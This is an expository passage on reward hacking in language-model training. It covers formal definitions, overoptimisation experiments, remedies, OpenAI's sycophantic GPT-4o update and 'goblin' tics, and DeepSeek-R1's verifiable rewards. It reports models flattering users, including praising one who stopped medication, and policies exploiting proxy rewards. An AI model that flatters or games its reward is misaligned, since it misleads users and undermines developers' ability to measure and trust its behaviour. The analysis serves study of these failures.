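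Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They found that this condition is extremely demanding. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy meets it only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant reward is useless for training because it makes every policy equally good.

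Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can fail the test. Suppose a poor, an adequate and an excellent answer have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the adequate answer earns 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the excellent answer 40% of the time and the poor one 60% of the time has a higher expected proxy reward, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, but a lower expected true reward, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Expected reward is a weighted average, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, as with the delivery robot's utilities.

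If a policy had to give the same answer every time, the proxy in this example would be unhackable, because a higher proxy reward would always mean a better answer. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist for any finite set of policies and for deterministic policies, but language models are stochastic.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that the definition is too restrictive to be useful, because it rules out the proxy in the example even though a policy that maximises that proxy would always give the excellent answer. They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the true objective, since bad results from optimising the latter are unsurprising. The condition can be relaxed by considering fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)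 applies the definition of Skalse and colleagues to just two, the optimised policy and the reference policy. The condition then rules out only the case in which one policy has the higher proxy reward and the other has the higher true reward, which is much closer to what a developer needs to know.

A reasonable proxy can fail even this weaker test. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) constructs an example with three possible responses. Each has a probability of being acceptable to the user and a score for an irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to reward. The reward gives 60% of the weight to acceptability and 40% to the irrelevant feature.

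| Response | Reference probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, this reward model looks good. It ranks the two common responses correctly, and its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. The only response it gets badly wrong makes up 2% of responses, so a test on a few dozen samples might well miss it.

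The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what happens as the penalty, whose strength Gans writes as λ, becomes weaker:

| λ | Probability of the third response | Expected reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
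| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first the policy mostly switches from the second response to the first, and acceptability improves. Once the second response has almost disappeared, the policy can raise the reward further only by switching from the first to the third. Each switch adds 0.02 to the reward but lowers acceptability by 0.5. Between the third and the last row, the reward rises by 0.023 while acceptability falls by more than half. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, in a case small enough to check by hand.

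The example was built to fail, so we can't use it to estimate how often real reward models behave like this. It does show why a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of what happens under strong optimisation.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but could not say how the safe amount of optimisation depends on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows.

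Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random collection. If the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses is on average about σ × √(2 ln m) above the mean when m is large. Two things limit m:

- The KL budget. A policy with budget K can do roughly as well as one that picks the best of e^K responses.
- The data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they provide no information about any others. Only a fraction p of the responses in the data is relevant to a particular prompt.

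Putting these together, they prove that no method of using the comparisons can achieve a gain greater than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

and that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit. The square root of K explains why gold scores at first rise roughly in proportion to d.

Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows slowly as data is added. If we ignore p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so multiplies the gain by √2, an increase of about 41%.

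To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a small language model write 600 responses to each, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and measured how high the gold score rose under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. They also calculated the best policy under a KL penalty by reweighting the same 8,192 responses.

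For the smallest proxy, several formulas were fitted to the peak gold scores of ten models. A formula's R² is the share of the variation in those scores that it accounts for.

| Peak gold score grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The first formula also fitted the larger proxies well, with an R² of at least 0.97. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

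These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, because growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse in every setting. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm rather than the logarithm itself is much weaker. For the smallest proxy the two are statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fits slightly better. The square root of the logarithm fits better for the larger proxies when the labels have no noise.

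Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so M grew only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of covering more prompts, and adding comparisons on the same prompts might help more or less than this. The researchers also did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which can lead a policy to write responses that the reference policy would almost never write.

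For a developer deciding when to stop optimizing, the theory suggests a KL budget that grows like log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify adding about 2.3 to the budget. In best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, that increase corresponds to drawing ten times as many responses. A smaller budget would leave some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one would gain no further information and risk exploiting the proxy's errors. The formula gives how fast the budget should grow but not its starting value, because nobody knows p for a real collection of prompts.

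### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to improve the proxy by collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model. Both move the peak further out, but neither removes it, and extra comparisons seem to improve the proxy slowly.

It matters when those comparisons are made. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent went wrong after the comparisons stopped, and Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate what fresh comparisons are worth. Suppose that a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

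R = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Using four rounds instead of one therefore adds β × d × ln 4, or about 1.4βd, to the gold score. The gain comes entirely from the β term, because new comparisons bring the reward model up to date with what the policy now writes but don't reduce the regressional loss. The researchers did not test this estimate, and it must fail for large k, since it implies that the gold score could grow without limit if the rounds were short enough.

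Removing the reward model does not solve the problem. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but Aouad and colleagues report that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with this method in 2024.

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. They tend to disagree about unfamiliar responses, so a developer can use their average as the reward, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. This helps only with errors that the models don't share. If every model has learned from the same comparisons that longer is better, they will all overrate a response with two pages of warnings. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

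Robust objectives instead allow for a limited amount of error in the reward model and optimise for the worst case. The resulting policy depends heavily on how the worst case is defined. Suppose three answers score 3, 2.5 and 0, and the errors in these scores could total up to 10 points. The usual approach maximises the lowest true reward the policy could receive. In the worst case, the answer it gives most often is 10 points worse than its score, so the best policy under this objective gives each answer a third of the time, including the one that scored 0.

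Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose minimising the worst possible regret. Regret is how much less the policy earns than the best policy would have earned if the true rewards had been known. In the worst case for regret, an answer that the policy rarely gives is 10 points better than its score. The policy that minimises worst-case regret gives the three answers 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. It still hedges but relies more on the reward model's ranking.

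The method was tested on a policy with 0.5 billion weights. Each result is an average of five training runs. The proxy agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a value function.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
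| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The regret method performed best, but its proxy score was still far above its gold score, and its gold score still fell if training went on too long. More strikingly, both ensembles and the worst-case reward made the policy more cautious but did worse than plain PPO. This is one small benchmark, run by Wang and colleagues to test their own method, so it is too little evidence to dismiss ensembles.

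The comparison of peaks also assumes perfect early stopping. The table shows each method at its best point, which the researchers could identify only because they had a gold score. They also used the gold model on a small set of prompts to estimate how wrong the proxy might be and to tune their method's settings.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked as well as a KL penalty. But the proxy score keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so a developer needs another measure to know when to stop. They could use a second reward model that isn't used in training or, better, new human comparisons. Both take far fewer resources as an occasional check than as a training signal. However, a developer who checks often enough and always keeps the best version will gradually start optimizing for the check as well.

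### A gold model is not a person

The most serious objection to these measurements is that they all use a reward model as the standard of truth. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, though most people would say the sponge is the right answer. By the gold model's scores, drawing 30,000 responses was better than drawing ten, even though it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

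Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the gap between the proxy and its labels. Human labelers introduce a second gap, between the labels and what people want. InstructGPT's labelers, for instance, seem to have favoured cautious answers even to easy questions. A reward model that copied such labelers perfectly would show no overoptimisation in this kind of experiment, yet a policy trained on it would still become too cautious. Adding random noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce this problem, because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a way that shared preferences don't.

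The proxy and gold models may also be too similar. Both were GPT-3 models in the 2022 experiments, so they could well make similar mistakes about the same texts. When a policy exploits a mistake they share, both scores rise and the experiment doesn't record the damage. For both reasons, the experiments probably understate how much a policy can lose when people are the true judges.

The rise and fall does not depend on gold models, since Stiennon and colleagues found it with human labelers. But the numbers may not carry over, so a developer can't look up a safe KL divergence in these papers and apply it to a new reward model. The developer has to ask people to compare responses from successive stages of training. These comparisons will catch a policy that has started to write nonsense, but are much less likely to catch one that has learned to write answers people like at first and later regret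 relying on.

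## Two ChatGPT failures traced to reward signals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A year later, OpenAI explained why its newer models kept putting goblins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced both habits to rewards used in training.

### The GPT-4o update

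OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It published its fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, but it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

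Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the harm by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model towards sycophancy when combined. The company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses, which likely amplified the shift. It did not describe the primary signal or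 publish any weights.

Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose, for example, that a man writes that he feels fine and has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets. The total reward is 0.4 higher for a reply that urges him to call his doctor than for one that congratulates him. If each of three changes moves the difference by 0.15 in favor of congratulation, the careful reply still scores 0.25 higher after any one change and 0.10 higher after any two. After all three, the congratulatory reply scores 0.05 higher. With a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, that small difference could make congratulation much more common.

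### Why the tests missed the flattery

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

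The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which were also the source of the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up votes should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good.

An experiment at Meta shows how misleading such a test can be. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a response with a heart, but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on this prediction, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1 than to the one with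 a weight of zero, and 28% more to the one with a weight of 0.3.

Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the model began ending replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they close a conversation. Anyone who judged only by hearts would have picked the version with the higher weight.

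Other researchers at Meta used such votes more cautiously when training chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). They ended up using their thumbs-up predictor only to select training examples, and based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing even when A/B results look good. In a shorter post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback. That should discourage answers that please people only for a moment, but long-term satisfaction is harder to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than heart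 reactions, and it is hard to know which response deserves the credit.

### Agreement in preference data

Researchers suspected well before 2025 that human feedback rewards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well a response matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though people also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but an effect of that size can still matter after strong optimisation, as in the example of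 blunt and gentle feedback.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each one, the model scored a reply that convincingly agreed with the user and replies that corrected the mistake. The agreeing reply scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though this may partly reflect higher scores for longer, more detailed answers. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so it was probably more persuasive than most replies people see.

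Agreeing with users is often appropriate, since many of them are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. They did this for three collections of human comparisons, including Anthropic's. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

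| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three collections the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The preference is often strongest when agreement is right. But Chatbot Arena's users, who vote on answers from competing chatbots, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Community Alignment, which sampled annotators across five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference against it.

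Who judges the answer may explain some of this variation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that feedback favours agreement more when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to choose the response that matches it. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it.

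Shapira and colleagues also worked out when optimisation increases agreement with a false belief. Consider the simplest case, in which every agreeing response scores g higher than every correcting one. If the reference policy agrees with probability p and the KL penalty has strength β, the best possible policy agrees with probability

p × exp(g/β) / (p × exp(g/β) + 1 − p)

When g and β are both 0.5, optimisation raises a 30% rate of agreement to 54%, but a 1% rate to only 2.7%. A model that rarely accepts the false belief before optimisation is therefore fairly safe unless the optimisation is strong. When rewards vary among the agreeing responses and among the rest, weak optimisation increases agreement if the agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

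To see how often that happens, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, but this requires a way to detect such agreement that still works when a policy is optimised against it.

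### Sycophancy before preference training

Much of the sycophancy seems to arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models at each major stage of training. Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

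This does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause. The models have only 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of their fine-tuning data. The smaller models may have picked up some of their sycophancy by imitating behavior that the larger models learned from a reward.

A broader study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), points in a similar direction. It tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development by having a user dispute a moral judgement. In most lines, the models already gave way to the user before post-training (the stages after pretraining), which then raised or lowered the average. However, which questions a finished model gave way on depended largely on its own post-training, so two models with the same pretrained base and similar average scores could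 fail on different questions.

These findings make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. If a model already tends to agree with users, a new reward could produce flattery merely by weakening whatever held that tendency back. Memory may also contribute. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

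### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

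The company then found that most of them came from "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for enthusiasm about science and playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained some of this, but the increase from one model to the next led OpenAI to suspect that training also contributed.

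For the audit, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare how each reward signal had scored responses that models wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

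Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word, because a response with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the response again, but it reports no such test. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model or from a language model prompted to grade responses against written criteria, so we can't tell whether the fault lay in training data or in the wording of a prompt.

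### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of the two words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. This is probably because the same network produces both kinds of response. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts, and the reward did not discourage the word elsewhere.

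Reused data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI trains later models partly on responses that earlier models wrote during reinforcement learning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those responses, the next model learns to imitate them during supervised fine-tuning and mentions goblins more often. Some of its responses may then become training data too.

OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

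OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered out training data containing creature words. Filtering works for a habit that a program can find by searching for words, but other habits may be harder to filter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that neutral preference data can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which model wrote the data.

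GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the version used in Codex. Like the edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, this took effect without retraining but left the habit in the weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction and allow the goblin references again.

### Two different faults

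If OpenAI's explanation is right, the thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o did measure users' approval. But approval is a poor proxy for a good answer, because people sometimes approve of flattery. Predicting their votes more accurately would not have fixed this, and might have made the model more flattering. OpenAI needed a different measure, or a stronger reward to counteract the thumbs-up reward.

The Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage a style, but it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, which had little to do with that style. A more accurate scorer would have helped in this case, since nobody had intended nerdy answers to mention goblins. The fault was also easier to demonstrate than flattery, because a program can count goblins, while recognising flattery requires judging whether the user deserves the praise.

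OpenAI did not publish measurements at successive stages of optimisation for either case, so it is unclear whether the two failures followed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in experiments.

### What a company's own account can establish

Only OpenAI has the reward scores, training data and usage records, so its posts are the best available evidence for when it made each change, which tests it ran and how often the models used a word. The posts are weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI could have tested its explanation of the GPT-4o failure by retraining the update without the thumbs-up signal and comparing the results. It reports no such experiment, and it published its account only a week after the release.

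The experiment by Han and colleagues is better evidence that rewarding approval can change a model's tone and make it less helpful, because their three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. But it used another company's model and a different button, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up votes affected GPT-4o's behaviour.

The evidence about the goblins is stronger. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks, tracked the habit with and without the prompt, and saw it decline in GPT-5.4 after retiring the personality. It has not published results from a model trained without the reward but with the same fine-tuning data. Those results would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused responses, and outsiders can't run the comparison.

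A company also decides which failures to explain and in how much detail. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that the post existed at all. Two cases that a company chose to publish are not enough to estimate how often its rewards go wrong, and they may overrepresent failures that users had already noticed.

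## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards from checkable answers

In an August 2024 post that Willison (2024) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that a chatbot's reward model is "just a vibe check". He argued that it scores how much raters tend to like a response rather than whether the response solves the problem, and that a policy soon learns to exploit it. He wanted something closer to the reward for winning a game, but asked how anyone could objectively score a joke, a summary, an answer to a vague question about installing software, or a program rewritten from Java into Python.

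Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason mostly from the kind of rewards Karpathy had found missing. To get these verifiable rewards, DeepSeek chose problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Nature published that September, describes the training. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher calls the model "quite influential" among people working on AI.

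### One point for a correct answer

DeepSeek began with a version called R1-Zero. It started from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and skipped supervised fine-tuning, because it suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover. A short instruction told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward was the sum of two written rewards:

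reward = accuracy + format

For a maths problem, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a programming problem, it depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. The model gets the format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers.

DeepSeek's training problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

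DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million in total, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. Unlike a learned reward, a program that compares two numbers doesn't become less accurate when the policy's writing becomes unusual.

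### Comparing an answer with its group

DeepSeek used these rewards to update the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, needs a value function, which is usually a network about as large as the policy. The value function has to predict the final reward from a partial response, which is especially difficult for long reasoning because the model may later retract what it has written.

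GRPO does without the value function. It draws a group of responses to the same question and calculates the advantage of response i as

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12 and two of eight responses end with 12. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct response and 0.0625 for each wrong one, so the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

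GRPO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped formula. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a false step in a response that ends with 12 becomes more likely along with the sound steps. Training on many responses should correct this if the false step usually leads to wrong answers.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
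| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct response, but the policy learns nothing from a group with no correct responses. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses per question. The chance that at least one of the 16 is correct is 93% if the policy solves the problem 15% of the time, but only 15% if it solves the problem 1% of the time. The method therefore depends on a pretrained model that can already solve some of the problems, and on problems of suitable difficulty.

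*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often draw far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because GRPO calculates a response's advantage only by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. GRPO's main benefit is that it uses fewer computing resources. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a set of maths problems, PPO did much worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO does not require a written reward, and the original experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned one. Researchers still use GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

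DeepSeek also let the policy move much further from its starting point than InstructGPT's developers had. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy, so the penalty still limited how quickly the policy changed but no longer kept it close to where it started. With a learned reward, this would have removed one of the main protections against overoptimisation.

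### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. During training, its share of correct responses rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 64 responses raised the score to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human contestants. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was one of the strongest reasoning models in January 2025, though later models have overtaken both.

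The responses also grew longer, up to thousands of tokens, and included more checking and backtracking. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had rewarded them directly. Responses in which the model caught its own errors presumably ended with the right answer more often, and GRPO made such responses more likely.

It is less clear how much of this ability was new. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made a model's most common answer correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of several answers was correct. The training seemed to make the model give correct answers more reliably without enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. That model had only 7 billion weights, and R1-Zero's training was far more extensive, so the same limit may not apply to R1-Zero.

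DeepSeek also acknowledges that its pretraining data contained many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek removed passages that shared long word sequences with test questions, but this method misses paraphrases. Leaked questions alone would not easily explain the rise from 15.6% to 77.9%, because pretraining ended before that rise began.

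Renting the computing power for R1-Zero and R1 would have cost about $294,000 in total, excluding pretraining. That total, which also leaves out salaries and the cost of preparing problems, is less than the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a typical contract for human preference data.

### Language mixing and the return of reward models

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response. The accuracy reward gave no weight to readability, so it did not discourage either problem. Readability was like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, though the damage here was mild and easy to see.

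For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable examples. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an additional written reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency steadily declined without this reward and remained stable with it, but the reward also made the model slightly worse at coding.

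GRPO can give such a small reward a large influence. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct, four of them entirely in English and four with 1% of their words in Chinese. The rewards differ by only 0.01, but dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and ran a final stage of reinforcement learning. This stage kept the written rewards for reasoning but added two reward models for general requests, whose answers no program could check. The first scored helpfulness. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of the company's language models had compared each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek balanced the lengths of the preferred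 and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The second scored safety and learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 before the final stage | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

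Codeforces is a site for programming contests. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard consist of open-ended requests, and the final stage raised both scores considerably. But a GPT-4 model judges the responses, so the improvement partly reflects how closely one model's preferences match another's.

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. It warns in *DeepSeek-R1* that training longer with them may lead to reward hacking. In one of its runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek thus applied the written rewards for thousands of steps and the learned ones for a few hundred. It describes large-scale reinforcement learning as an open problem for tasks that lack a reliable reward, such as writing.

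### A checker is also a proxy

A test of the final answer is a proxy for solving problems, as Karpathy said of the reward model. The test ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. This hardly matters for problems like those in the AIME, where a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, but it matters more for multiple-choice questions. A policy that guesses at random among four options is right about a quarter of the time, and in a group with that success rate, each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73.

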